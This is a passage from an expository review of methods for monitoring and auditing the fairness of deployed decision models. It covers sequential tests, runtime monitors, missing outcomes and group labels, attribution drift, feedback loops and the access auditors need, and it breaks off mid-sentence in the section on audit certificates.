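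new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (output for a − output for b))

The sceptic sets the stake λ before seeing the pair, using only earlier results. If λ is 0.3, wealth rises by 30% when the model approves only the person from group a, falls by 30% when it approves only the person from group b, and otherwise stays the same. If the model is fair, a rise and a fall are equally likely, so no betting strategy can make money on average. The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches £20, because a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance of a fair model ever triggering it to 5%, however long the betting continues.

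The lender in the first section approved 65% of group a and 50% of group b. In 32.5% of pairs, only the person from group a gets a loan, and in 17.5%, only the person from group b does. With the best stake, 0.3, the sceptic's wealth would typically reach £20 after about 130 pairs. The real method takes longer because it starts with a stake of zero and has to learn. A test of equal opportunity would use only applicants who would repay. This lender approves 80% of them in both groups, so the sceptic would have no advantage.

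Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. Up to a constant, the expected number of pairs is at most

(1 / gap²) × log( 1 / (gap² × α) )

where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. Since few models have a gap of exactly zero, Chugg and colleagues also provide a version that ignores gaps below a chosen tolerance. The waiting time then depends on the excess over the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points, a 15-point gap takes about as long to detect as a 5-point gap would with no tolerance.

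The limit on false alarms still holds when the data change, as long as the gap stays at zero. If a gap opens and persists, the test eventually detects it, but it can miss a gap that opens and then closes. An alarm is evidence that the model has been unfair at some point, but it does not show how large the gap is or whether it still exists.

Chugg and colleagues tested the method on data about credit default, income and health insurance. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit and, for a given false alarm rate, almost always detected unfairness fastest. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps on the income data, all the methods took longer to detect unfairness, and even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its false alarm limit, because it assumes that the data do not change over time. The paper gives the income model's gap as about 1.1, which is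 impossible for a difference between two rates and is probably a misprint for 0.11, but the comparison between methods does not depend on this figure.

A CUSUM will also raise a false alarm eventually, and its designer can control only how often. This suits a hospital that can investigate an occasional false alarm. For an auditor who intends to accuse a company of discrimination, we prefer the betting test because it limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

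### Runtime monitors from formal methods

Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software, have developed runtime monitors. These observe a system's decisions one at a time and update an estimate after each. What a monitor can estimate depends on how its designers assume the data will change. The table is based on the survey by Cano and colleagues.

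| Assumption | What the monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | The gap among decisions already made |
| The rates never change | The present and future gap |
| Events follow fixed probabilities that depend on the current state | The long-run gap, and in some cases the near future |
| Each event changes the rates by a known amount | The present gap |

Without assumptions, no monitor can estimate the long-run gap, because a lender that has refused everyone so far could approve everyone from tomorrow.

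The monitor in Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, allows the population to change in response to decisions. In their lending example, it estimates the difference between two groups' average credit scores. A repaid loan raises a borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, so in a group of 1,000 people, 40 repayments and 10 defaults raise the average by 0.03 points. The monitor subtracts these known changes from the scores it observes, estimates the original average, and adds the changes back:

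current average ≈ mean of (observed score − changes before it) + all changes so far

In simulations of lending, the monitor tracked the true difference closely and took about 3 microseconds per update. A lender that maximised profit produced a smaller difference in credit scores than one that equalised opportunity, as earlier work had already shown. A second monitor compared how likely an agency was to discover incidents in two places, and took 28 microseconds.

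Henzinger and colleagues say they make almost no assumptions about the lender or its customers, but their monitor requires an exact rule for how each event changes the average. Real credit scores also change when people borrow elsewhere or lose their jobs. The monitor would not include these changes in its running total, so its interval could exclude the true difference. Its guarantee is also only pointwise, meaning that it applies to each time separately and not to all times at once.

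*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the system is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state and never changes. Its monitors can estimate demographic parity, equal opportunity and other measures, with either a pointwise or a uniform guarantee, and take less than a millisecond per update. If the monitor sees only part of each state, such as an applicant's group but not their credit score, the system must also already have settled into its long-run pattern, and the user must know an upper limit on how long settling takes.

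Cano and colleagues illustrate why this limit matters with two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the system rarely switches coins, a simple monitor will record a long run of heads and report a bias with high confidence, even though heads and tails balance out over time. Still, a recession or a new version of the model would change the probabilities themselves, and these monitors are built on the assumption that those probabilities stay fixed. They are therefore better suited to measuring a stable system precisely than to detecting drift.

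*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making monitors easier to write and read. A user enters a fairness rule in nearly mathematical form, and FairMon plots the rates over the whole history or a sliding window and marks every violation. A rule for true positive rates in the COMPAS data takes 13 lines, compared with 30 in the researchers' earlier system.

When data are scarce, FairMon can move its estimate of a rate towards a value the user considers plausible. Under the usual formula, if that value is 50% and has the weight of 10 people, two approvals out of two give an estimate of 7/12, or 58%, instead of 100%. This avoids some false alarms but can hide a real gap in a small group. Baumeister and colleagues' rules compare estimated rates with a fixed threshold, so they do not limit the chance of a false alarm.

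FairMon also works with a public EU database of content moderation decisions. Instagram alone adds about 5.5 million records a day, and loading only the relevant records cut loading time by 93% for one rule. Baumeister and colleagues examined the Google Play Store in December 2025. Automated systems made over 90% of moderation decisions on Italian and English content. For German content, the share was often below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest that a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages may explain this pattern, but they cannot confirm it from the database. The pattern also does not show whether users were worse off in any language.

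### After an alarm

The same alarm can have several causes, and the best response depends on which one it is. The gap between two groups may widen because the economy has changed, because a new branch attracts different applicants, because a software update has started recording one group's income incorrectly, or by chance.

Complete records can help analysts work out why fairness has changed. A wider selection gap with unchanged error rates in each group suggests a base-rate shift, while lower repayment among applicants with the same details suggests a concept shift. Analysts can also compare the date when a cumulative sum was last zero with the dates of software updates to see whether an update might explain the change.

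Automated diagnosis is less dependable. Roy and colleagues built a procedure to test whether a gap came from the model's reliance on proxies or from errors in the recorded outcomes. It was right in all 144 cases where at most one of these problems was present and the researchers correctly specified which inputs were proxies. When they specified the wrong inputs, it failed to identify the model as the cause in all 48 cases, reporting no material disparity in 36 and attributing the gap to errors in the recorded outcomes in 12. Nothing in the output indicated that it had failed. When both problems were present, it identified only one because its rule allows a single answer.

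An organisation has four main responses:

- Retraining on recent data makes sense after a concept shift. The organisation may have to wait until it has enough new cases from the smaller group.
- Recalibration corrects the predicted risks but, as the veterans' hospitals showed, it can leave a gap unchanged or widen it.
- New thresholds for each group can reduce a gap in decisions directly, where the law allows them.
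- Suspending the model limits harm while staff investigate, but only if the decisions that replace it are fairer.

Roy and colleagues compared recalibration alone with recalibration followed by new thresholds in 48 simulated runs. Recalibrating each group separately improved calibration in 33 runs but narrowed the equalized-odds gap in only 19 and widened it in 28. New thresholds narrowed the gap in all 48, from an average of 51 points to 22. The researchers chose the thresholds to reduce this gap and tested them on patients from the same simulated population, so the result does not show that the thresholds would still narrow the gap after another shift.

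Cano and colleagues describe a more drastic option, an "enforcer" that overrides individual decisions to keep a fairness measure within a set range. If a group's approval rate had fallen too low, the enforcer could approve an applicant from that group whom the model would have refused. This can guarantee that the measure stays within range, but two identical applicants might get different decisions because of who applied before them.

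Whichever response the organisation chooses, it has to restart the monitor. If it measures a new baseline just after the repair, that baseline will include any gap that remains, and a monitor like that of Roy and colleagues will raise an alarm only if the gap widens again.

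## Monitoring when outcomes or group membership are missing

Few organisations have the complete, timely records needed for the monitors in the previous section. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and often does not know its applicants' race. The table shows which fairness measures the lender can still calculate in each case.

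| Missing information | Measures still available |
|---|---|
| Recent outcomes | Demographic parity now, the others after a delay |
| Outcomes of refused applicants | Demographic parity and predictive parity |
| All outcomes | Demographic parity and gaps in scores |
| Group membership | None directly |

### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose a lender has to wait two years to find out whether a borrower repays. Its error rates would describe only people who applied at least two years ago. In the previous section, a cumulative sum took five months to raise an alarm about a constant gap of 7 points. With the delay, it would take 29 months, and the lender would be making unfair decisions throughout.

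Using whatever outcomes have arrived is faster but can be misleading, because a lender learns of a default when it happens but of a full repayment only at the end of the loan. Suppose 20% of borrowers in each group eventually default. Half of the defaults in group a happen in the first year, compared with three quarters in group b, perhaps because its members have smaller savings. After one year, the recorded default rates are 10% and 15%, a gap that will disappear by the end of the second year. The lender could avoid this false alarm by comparing each group's rate with its rate for earlier loans at the same age, but only if the timing of defaults has not changed.

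### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit and financial auditing.

The 2,000 loan applicants from the first section show how selective labels can create a gap. The model is correct for 80% of applicants in each group. But the lender only knows the outcomes of the 1,150 people it approved, and among them the model is correct for 92.3% of group a and 80% of group b. A monitor that used only these records would report a 12.3-point accuracy gap that does not exist among all applicants.

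Selective labels can also hide a gap. Suppose the lender approved only 300 of the 500 people in group b who would repay, instead of 400. The group's true positive rate would drop to 60%, 20 points below group a's. But everyone who repaid a loan had been approved for one, so the true positive rate in the lender's records is 100% for both groups. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that the gap in true positive rates among accepted people is zero, whatever the real gap is.

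Without assumptions about the refused applicants, a lender can learn very little from its records about the gap in true positive rates. In the original example, the lender refused 350 people in group a and 500 in group b. Group a's true positive rate could be anywhere from 63%, if all its refused applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. Group b's could be anywhere from 44% to 100%. The gap could therefore be anything from 37 points in favour of group b to 56 points in favour of group a.

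*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two common responses. One is to treat the accepted people as if they were the whole population, which leads to the errors above. The other, which lenders call reject inference, is to estimate the missing outcomes, for example with a model trained on accepted applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those estimates affect the measured gap. For the difference between two groups' repayment rates,

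estimated gap = true gap + (refusal rate in a × error in a) − (refusal rate in b × error in b)

where the error is the predicted repayment rate among refused applicants minus the real one. The lender refuses 35% of group a and 50% of group b, and the true gap is 25 points. If its estimates are 10 points too high for refused applicants in group a and 30 points too high in group b, the estimated gap is 25 + 3.5 − 15 = 13.5 points. Almost half of the difference has disappeared.

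If the estimated gap and the distortion caused by the estimates are both below 5 points, the true gap on this measure is at most 10 points. The lender cannot observe the distortion directly because it depends on the refused applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from accepted applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble refused ones. This works poorly if the lender has accepted hardly anyone like the refused applicants.

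### Missing group membership

US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race or ethnicity, as *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) explains. Analysts therefore often infer race from names and addresses. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on surnames with census data on where people live:

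P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

For example, suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are black and 60% are white. If black people are twice as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds change from 40:60 to 80:60, and the probability that the applicant is black rises to 57%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

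*STRATA* (2025) cites an overall error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voter records. The effect of such errors on a fairness gap depends on who the method misclassifies. Suppose a lender approves 650 of 1,000 applicants in group a and 500 of 1,000 in group b, a gap of 15 percentage points, and a proxy assigns 150 people from each group to the other.

| Approved among the 150 misclassified people | Measured rate, group a | Measured rate, group b | Measured gap |
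|---|---|---|---|
| The same share as in the rest of their group | 62.75% | 52.25% | 10.5 points |
| 60 from group a, 120 from group b | 71% | 44% | 27 points |

The second row could describe a segregated city, where the proxy misclassifies members of group b who live in richer areas and members of group a who live in poorer ones. The error rate is 15% in both rows, but the first row understates the gap and the second nearly doubles it. In earlier work cited in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), Awasthi and colleagues likewise found only a weak relationship between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting gap estimate. *STRATA* cites a study by Greenwald and colleagues that found proxy errors distorted measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

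Analysts who use estimated probabilities to assign each person to one group must choose a cut-off, such as 80%. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found on mortgage data that the bias in the estimated gap depended on this choice. Using the probabilities as weights avoids the cut-off, but *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard estimates are still biased unless race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. Direct racial discrimination among such people would break that condition, so the method is least reliable when discrimination is present.

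Proxies also go out of date. If people move and the random misclassification rate rises from 15% to 25%, the measured gap in the first row falls from 10.5 points to 7.5. A monitor would show an improvement, although the lender's decisions are as unequal as before.

An alternative is to calculate the range of gaps between groups that the data allow. Suppose the lender knows only how many people from each group applied in each of two neighbourhoods, and how many people it approved in each neighbourhood in total.

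| | Applicants from a | Applicants from b | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood 1 | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| Neighbourhood 2 | 10 | 90 | 40 |

Between 0 and 10 of the approved applicants in the first neighbourhood belong to group b, and between 30 and 40 in the second. The lender therefore approved 30% to 50% of group b and 60% to 80% of group a, a gap of between 10 and 50 percentage points. This range is wide, but it shows that group b has the lower approval rate. If each neighbourhood had 50 applicants from each group, the gap could be up to 70 percentage points in either direction. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* concludes that proxies alone generally cannot determine such gaps.

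Data on group membership can also arrive late. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, studied the records of more than 5 million patients at over 1,000 US primary care practices. The records include the date of every update, so the researchers could compare the figures an analyst would have calculated at the time with those calculated once more patients' race was known. Delays were widespread and varied by race. At individual practices, it was not unusual for estimates of how common a condition or outcome was to be off by 10 percentage points or more.

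Such errors can arise if frequent visitors report their race sooner, because early figures then over-represent people with chronic illnesses. Gosciak and colleagues also tried inferring missing race data from first name, surname and address. The inferences were fairly accurate for individuals but did not significantly reduce the errors across all the health outcomes they examined.

### Comparing scores between groups

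If an organisation knows people's groups but not their outcomes, it can compare the scores its model gives to each group. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, sort each group's scores from lowest to highest, divide them into the same number of equal bins, and calculate for each bin

disparity = average score in group 1 − average score in group 2

Using several bins can reveal differences that an overall average hides. If everyone in group 1 scores 50, while half of group 2 scores 30 and half scores 70, both groups average 50. With two bins, the disparities are +20 and −20.

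Ghosh and colleagues tested FairCanary on a simulated model that predicts salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, they introduced a bug that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. With a single bin, the disparity went from an average of $156 on the first day to −$8,677 on the second. FairCanary also compares the average feature attributions of the two groups, and this comparison correctly identified education as the source.

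The change is puzzlingly large, about twice what the published set-up implies. A fifth of the women should have had a postgraduate degree, worth $20,000 in the model, so the bug should have lowered women's average by about $4,000. The direction is still right, and the test shows an advantage over threshold-based measures. Ghosh and colleagues also compared the shares of women and men with predicted salaries above $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. A 20-point limit on the difference between these shares missed the bug at all three levels, and a rule requiring a ratio of at least 80% caught it only at $200,000.

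A gap in scores does not necessarily mean that a model has become unfair. If a recession affects one group more than another, a well-calibrated model should predict different risks for the two groups. FairCanary would report a growing disparity in that case, as it would with the bug. Its developers recommend using it alongside measures that require outcomes.

### Tracking changes in feature attributions

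A simple drift test compares the distribution of each input in old and new data. It can raise an alarm about an input the model ignores, or miss a change in how two inputs occur together. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed comparing feature attributions instead. The version in Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, works as follows:

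1. Calculate SHAP values for the model's predictions on held-out data from the original population.
2. Calculate SHAP values for the same model's predictions on new data.
3. Train a second, simple model to tell the old SHAP values from the new ones.
4. Test the second model on cases it has not seen. An AUC of about 0.5 means it cannot tell them apart, while a higher AUC indicates a shift.

The second model's coefficients show which inputs contribute to the shift. The method needs neither outcomes nor group membership.

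In one simulation, a model predicted the product of two inputs. The researchers raised the correlation between the inputs from 0 to 0.2 without changing either input's distribution. Separate tests of the two inputs detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests of their SHAP values detected the change with near certainty. In another simulation, the researchers shifted an input that had no relation to the outcome. A test of that input raised an alarm, but the SHAP values and predictions correctly stayed the same.

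*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares the method with several alternatives as a shift grows. The table shows the correlation between each method's output and the size of the shift, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Changing correlation, simulated data | Growing share of a new group, real data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test of each input | 0.01 | 0.99 |
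| Classifier comparing inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier comparing SHAP values | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The large advantage over input tests appeared only in the simulation, which was designed to defeat tests of one input at a time. The classifier was a logistic regression, which cannot detect a changed correlation from the raw inputs, so a more flexible classifier would probably have done better. On real data, the simplest input test was as good as the SHAP method. Comparing predictions, which requires no explanations, worked almost as well as the SHAP method in both cases. The attributions are therefore mainly useful for helping to locate a shift. When Mougan and colleagues applied a model of commuting times from California in 2014 to other places in 2018, the SHAP values differed most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status.

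None of these tests measured whether an alarm coincided with a change in a fairness gap, and either can occur without the other. In the earlier postcode example, suppose 55% of each group lives in the favoured districts. People then move until the shares are 80% for group A and 30% for group B. Overall, 55% of applicants still live there, so the postcodes, predictions and SHAP values of all applicants are distributed as before, but the gap in approval rates has grown from zero to 50 points.

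Mougan Navarro offers a second tool, the Equal Treatment Inspector, that could detect this. It trains a classifier to guess each person's group from the SHAP values, so it does need group membership. If the classifier can do no better than chance, the groups' attributions have the same distribution, and so do their predictions. The reverse is not true, because one input can favour a group while another counts equally against it. For the postcode model, the AUC is

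0.5 + (gap in approval rates) / 2

so it would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. In this case, the tool adds nothing to a count of approvals. It is more informative when differences in treatment cancel out in the final score.

### A simulated test in credit scoring

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* tested whether updating explanations as data change can also improve fairness. It used lending records for 2015 to 2024 that it describes as "built to mirror" real economic and demographic changes. In the simulated recession mentioned earlier, unemployment rose from about 5% to over 15%. The paper also calls the whole period a simulation and leaves tests on real bank data to future work.

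One of its methods replaces SHAP's fixed reference data with a sliding window of recent applicants. The paper reports that this made explanations more stable and reduced the gap in selection rates by 2.6 points on average. But changing the reference data affects only the explanations, not who gets a loan. The smaller gap probably came from recalibrating the results for each group, which the researchers also did.

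The explanations had little room to become more stable. On one measure of their similarity between consecutive years, where 1 means identical, ordinary SHAP already scored between 0.991 and 0.998, and the new methods averaged about 0.995. The model also detected very few defaults. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was generally below 0.07 out of 1. A model that flags almost nobody will have similar selection rates in every group, so the small gaps between groups in the study are not strong evidence of fairness.

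### Changes that no monitor can detect without outcomes

Suppose the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, but the inputs, the groups and the model stay the same. The scores depend only on the inputs and the model. The same is true of feature attributions, since their reference data also consist of inputs. All the information available to the monitor therefore has the same distribution as before, and

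P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm if nothing had changed)

The right-hand side is the monitor's false alarm rate. If that rate is 5%, the monitor will also raise an alarm 5% of the time after the change, no matter how serious the change is, how much data the monitor has, or which algorithm it uses.

In the earlier recession example, half of group b's would-be repayers lost their jobs after applying. If group a was unaffected, the recession opened a 20-point gap in false positive rates. But every application was the same as it would have been without the recession, so FairCanary, the SHAP method and any input test would have had nothing to detect.

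In an example from the 2022 paper by Mougan and colleagues, SHAP values do reveal such a change, but the example compares a model trained on the old outcomes with one trained on the new. A lender with the new outcomes could calculate its error rates directly. The 2023 paper states that the method cannot detect concept shift, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that impossibility theorems limit attempts to estimate a model's fairness without outcomes.

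Real recessions usually change applications too, because some people lose their jobs before they apply. A monitor may then raise an alarm, but it cannot measure how much the error rates have changed unless someone assumes how the inputs and outcomes are related. For example, the formula that estimates a base rate from a selection rate assumes that error rates have stayed the same. Early signs of the outcome, such as missed first payments, are more useful because they provide new information about repayment. But they are only partial evidence, and they may predict default better in one group than in another.

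### Decisions that change later data

A model's decisions can affect the data that its developers later use to check or retrain it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and a police department has ten patrols that each record ten incidents a year wherever they go. For historical reasons, six patrols start in district 1 and four in district 2. Each year, a model predicts crime from the previous year's records, and the department moves one patrol to the district with the higher prediction.

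| Year | Patrols in districts 1 and 2 | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 60 and 40 |
| 2 | 7 and 3 | 70 and 30 |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 80 and 20 |
| 4 | 9 and 1 | 90 and 10 |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 100 and 0 |

By the fifth year, the records show no crime in district 2. If the department instead allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split would stay at six and four indefinitely. The model's predictions would match the records every year, and a monitor comparing them would find no errors. The predictions and the records both depend on where the patrols go, so comparing them provides no information about the true amount of crime.

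Lending has a similar problem. If a lender wrongly refuses everyone with a certain kind of employment, it never learns that they would have repaid, and a retrained model will probably refuse them again. Refusals may also make people poorer, which lowers their later scores. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a policy can be fair in each round of decisions and still lead to unfairness over time.

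In medicine, a model's success can make its predictions look wrong. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) explain in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that if doctors act on a warning and prevent the predicted event, later data will understate the patient's original risk. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients in each of two groups a 40% risk of a complication, and hospitals treat anyone above 30%. Treatment halves the risk, but only patients in group a have good access to it. Hospitals then record 20 complications in group a and 40 in group b.

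A monitor would show that the model is accurate for group b and overestimates the risk for group a, so group a's better care would look like a bias against it. If the hospital recalibrated the model for each group, group a's predicted risk would fall to 20%, below the treatment threshold, so its patients would lose the treatment and their complications would rise to 40 again. The hospital could avoid this by recording who received treatment and taking it into account, but methods for updating models safely in this situation are still being developed.

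At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, researchers tracked the ratio of actual readmissions to the number a model predicted. The ratio may have begun to fall in the last year of the study, which ended in March 2022. The researchers point out that this could mean either that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate.

### Randomised checks and their costs

The most direct remedy for selective outcomes is to make some decisions at random. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) cites earlier work showing that learning from such data requires this kind of randomness, called exploration. If a lender approves a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, it can estimate how many of them would repay without assuming how they differ from other approved applicants. The sample can also reveal a concept shift among these applicants, although the lender still has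 to wait for the outcomes.

Suppose the lender approves a random tenth of the people its model refuses. The table shows the expected results for the 2,000 applicants.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the model | 350 | 500 |
| Approved at random | 35 | 50 |
| Of these, repay | 15 | 10 |
| Of these, default | 20 | 40 |

Multiplying the repayers by ten gives 150 in group a and 100 in group b, so the lender can correctly estimate that its model's true positive rate is 80% in both groups. If each default costs £5,000 and each repaid loan earns £500, the check costs £287,500. The 95% interval for group b is still wide, at about 72% to 90%. The check may also leave the 60 people who default with debts they cannot pay and worse credit records.

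The lender could save money by sampling mainly from applicants just below the threshold, who are more likely to repay. However, it would learn little about people with much lower scores. Valdrighi and colleagues built exploration into an algorithm that learns which applicants to accept. In partly simulated environments, it performed about as well and as fairly as an algorithm that was given everyone's true outcome.

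Random checks are harder to justify in some fields than in others. A police department can send a few patrols to randomly chosen places, but it will record fewer incidents elsewhere and stop more innocent people in the chosen places. A hospital can delay a new warning system in randomly chosen wards while the system's benefits are uncertain, but it cannot ethically withhold a treatment known to work. When group membership is missing, an organisation can ask a random sample of people to state their group, where the law allows it, although those who answer may differ from those who refuse. Each of these samples describes only the period in which it was collected, so the organisation has to repeat the check, and pay for it again, as its population changes.

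## What an external audit can establish

An external auditor faces the same problems as an organisation's own monitoring team, including small samples, late outcomes and missing group data, and also depends on the organisation for access to the system. What an audit can establish depends on that access and on whether the model and the population later change. Some laws now require external audits, as the next section describes.

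### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor submits inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on audits of leading AI companies, also lists interviews with staff, executives and board members.

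Fairness audits need data about people too, and an auditor may have such data without any access to the model.

| What the auditor has | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of decisions and outcomes by group | How large were the gaps in past decisions? | Which inputs caused them? |
| Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Does changing an applicant's sex change the decision? | How large is the gap among real applicants? |
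| Records of real people, with decisions and outcomes | How large is the gap for any recorded group? | Do the records cover everyone? |
| Model internals | Does the model represent a protected attribute, and does it use it? | Are the results fair for the people it serves? |
| Documents and staff | Why did the developer choose these inputs and cut-offs? How do employees use the scores? | How does the model behave in practice? |

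An external audit can produce legal evidence of discrimination using only counts of a model's correct and incorrect predictions for each group. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a 2021 investigation of a Dutch fraud detection model for childcare allowances. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had no access to the model or its inputs, only to confusion matrices for different groups. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. In another Dutch case, the student grant agency DUO gave external auditors data and documents. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the audits showed that DUO's algorithm had a discriminatory impact and led to recourse for the people affected.

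### Whether outputs are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a system's outputs. An AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor finds only the failures that the chosen inputs trigger. A model can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased, and outputs reveal little about how to repair a fault.

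Examining a model's internals gives an auditor a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could detect those politics from the chatbot's internal representations, the auditor would have some reassurance that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers this way, even on questions nobody had tested. The same reasoning applies to race or sex, with the same caveat as for adversarial training.

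Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access, which lets the auditor query the model and observe its outputs. Models with the same training data, training procedure or architecture can still differ in fairness, so the auditor needs the deployed model's outputs to see how it behaves. Testing outputs also reveals few trade secrets, and the auditor can reuse the same test when the developer replaces the model.

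The two papers' positions differ less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that outputs cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which much of US law takes into account, or whether the developer followed good practice. An auditor needs a model's outputs and suitable data about people to show that its results are unequal, and usually needs more to show why.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on simulated data and calculated each one's true gap in average predictions. They then trained neural networks to estimate the gap from 4 to 100 queries, with access ranging from the classifier's predictions alone to all its hidden layers. More queries and larger estimating networks improved the estimates more than deeper access did. But access was decisive in a second task, where the networks had to tell whether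 a reported answer was really the model's answer to the query.

The classifiers had only five inputs, and a real auditor would not have hundreds of similar models with known gaps to learn from. The first result is still plausible for larger models, because a selection gap is the difference between two average outputs, and seeing a model's internals does not make the sample larger.

### Who has to prove what

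Cen and Alur also show how evidence from outputs can fit into legal procedure. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis corresponds to the legal presumption.

Suppose the largest permitted gap in selection rates is 10 points, and the auditor samples 500 people from each group. If both rates are near 50%, a one-sided 95% confidence limit lies about 5 points from the observed gap. If the law presumes that the company complies, the auditor must observe a gap above about 15 points to prove a violation. If the law presumes a violation, the company needs an observed gap below about 5 points to prove compliance. Between about 5 and 15 points, the outcome depends on the presumption, much as with the "optimist" and "pessimist" of Himmelreich and colleagues.

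A presumption of violation, like the pessimist's rule, gives the company a reason to supply more data. Cen and Alur add that a test can reject a presumption but not confirm it, so an audit that presumes compliance can never prove a model is fair.

### The data an auditor needs

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models. One predicted reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and the other predicted public health insurance coverage for 221,702 people in New York. The researchers reduced the quality of the auditor's data in several ways and compared the measured racial gap with the gap found in a full audit.

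| What the auditor received | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 people | Estimates varied widely |
| Records with some inputs missing | Estimates became unreliable after the loss of the 2 or 3 least important inputs (insurance) or the 5 to 7 least important (parole) |
| Records with 1% of important values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% of estimates fell within the full audit's 95% interval |
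| Synthetic records | Gaps shrank or disappeared |
| Counts by group with random noise added | Estimates were generally accurate, except with small samples or very strong noise |

When the true gap in the parole model was 7 points, more than 10% of estimates based on 1,000 people had the wrong sign, as did about a quarter of those based on 500. Random sampling from one fixed model would produce the wrong sign only about 1% of the time with 1,000 people and about 5% with 500. The higher figures probably also include variation from retraining the model and resampling the audit data.

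Missing inputs cause errors when the auditor has to run the model on incomplete records. If the records already contain the model's decisions, the auditor can calculate a selection gap without the inputs.

Synthetic records are artificial data that imitate the statistical patterns of real data. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data in which treatment appeared equal whether the real gap in treatment was small or large. An organisation that shared such data to protect privacy could therefore unintentionally mislead an auditor.

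Publishing noisy counts protects privacy with much less loss of accuracy. The method, called differential privacy, adds random noise to each count so that no single person's record affects it much. A setting, ε, controls the amount of noise, and each count changes by 1/ε people on average. Zaccour and colleagues found that ε = 0.5 was sufficient for reliable audits of 1,000 people. Each count then changes by about two people, or 0.4 percentage points in a group of 500. However, an auditor who has only counts cannot investigate the causes of a gap or check groups that the organisation left out.

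An auditor can also save queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, update this statistic after each query:

Λ = log( highest likelihood with a gap above the tolerance / highest likelihood with a gap within it )

The likelihood ratio is high when the results support a violation and low when they support compliance. The lender in the first section approved 65% of group a and 50% of group b. With a tolerance of 10 points, results from 100 applicants in each group are 1.3 times as likely under a violation as under compliance. With 1,000 from each group, the ratio rises to about 13, still below the threshold of 19 that classical sequential tests use for error rates of 5%.

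Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits of models near the tolerance often ended without a verdict. Using the model's scores instead of its decisions could greatly reduce the queries needed to compare selection rates, but helped little near the tolerance. Such an audit also measures the gap in average scores, which is not the same as the gap in decisions. Audits of equal opportunity needed more data because they could use only people with a positive outcome. The researchers treat their stopping levels as working rules, so the method does not guarantee a particular error rate.

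### What a certificate covers

Suppose an auditor takes a random sample of 500 people from each of two groups, and the model selects about half of each. The 95% interval for the selection gap is

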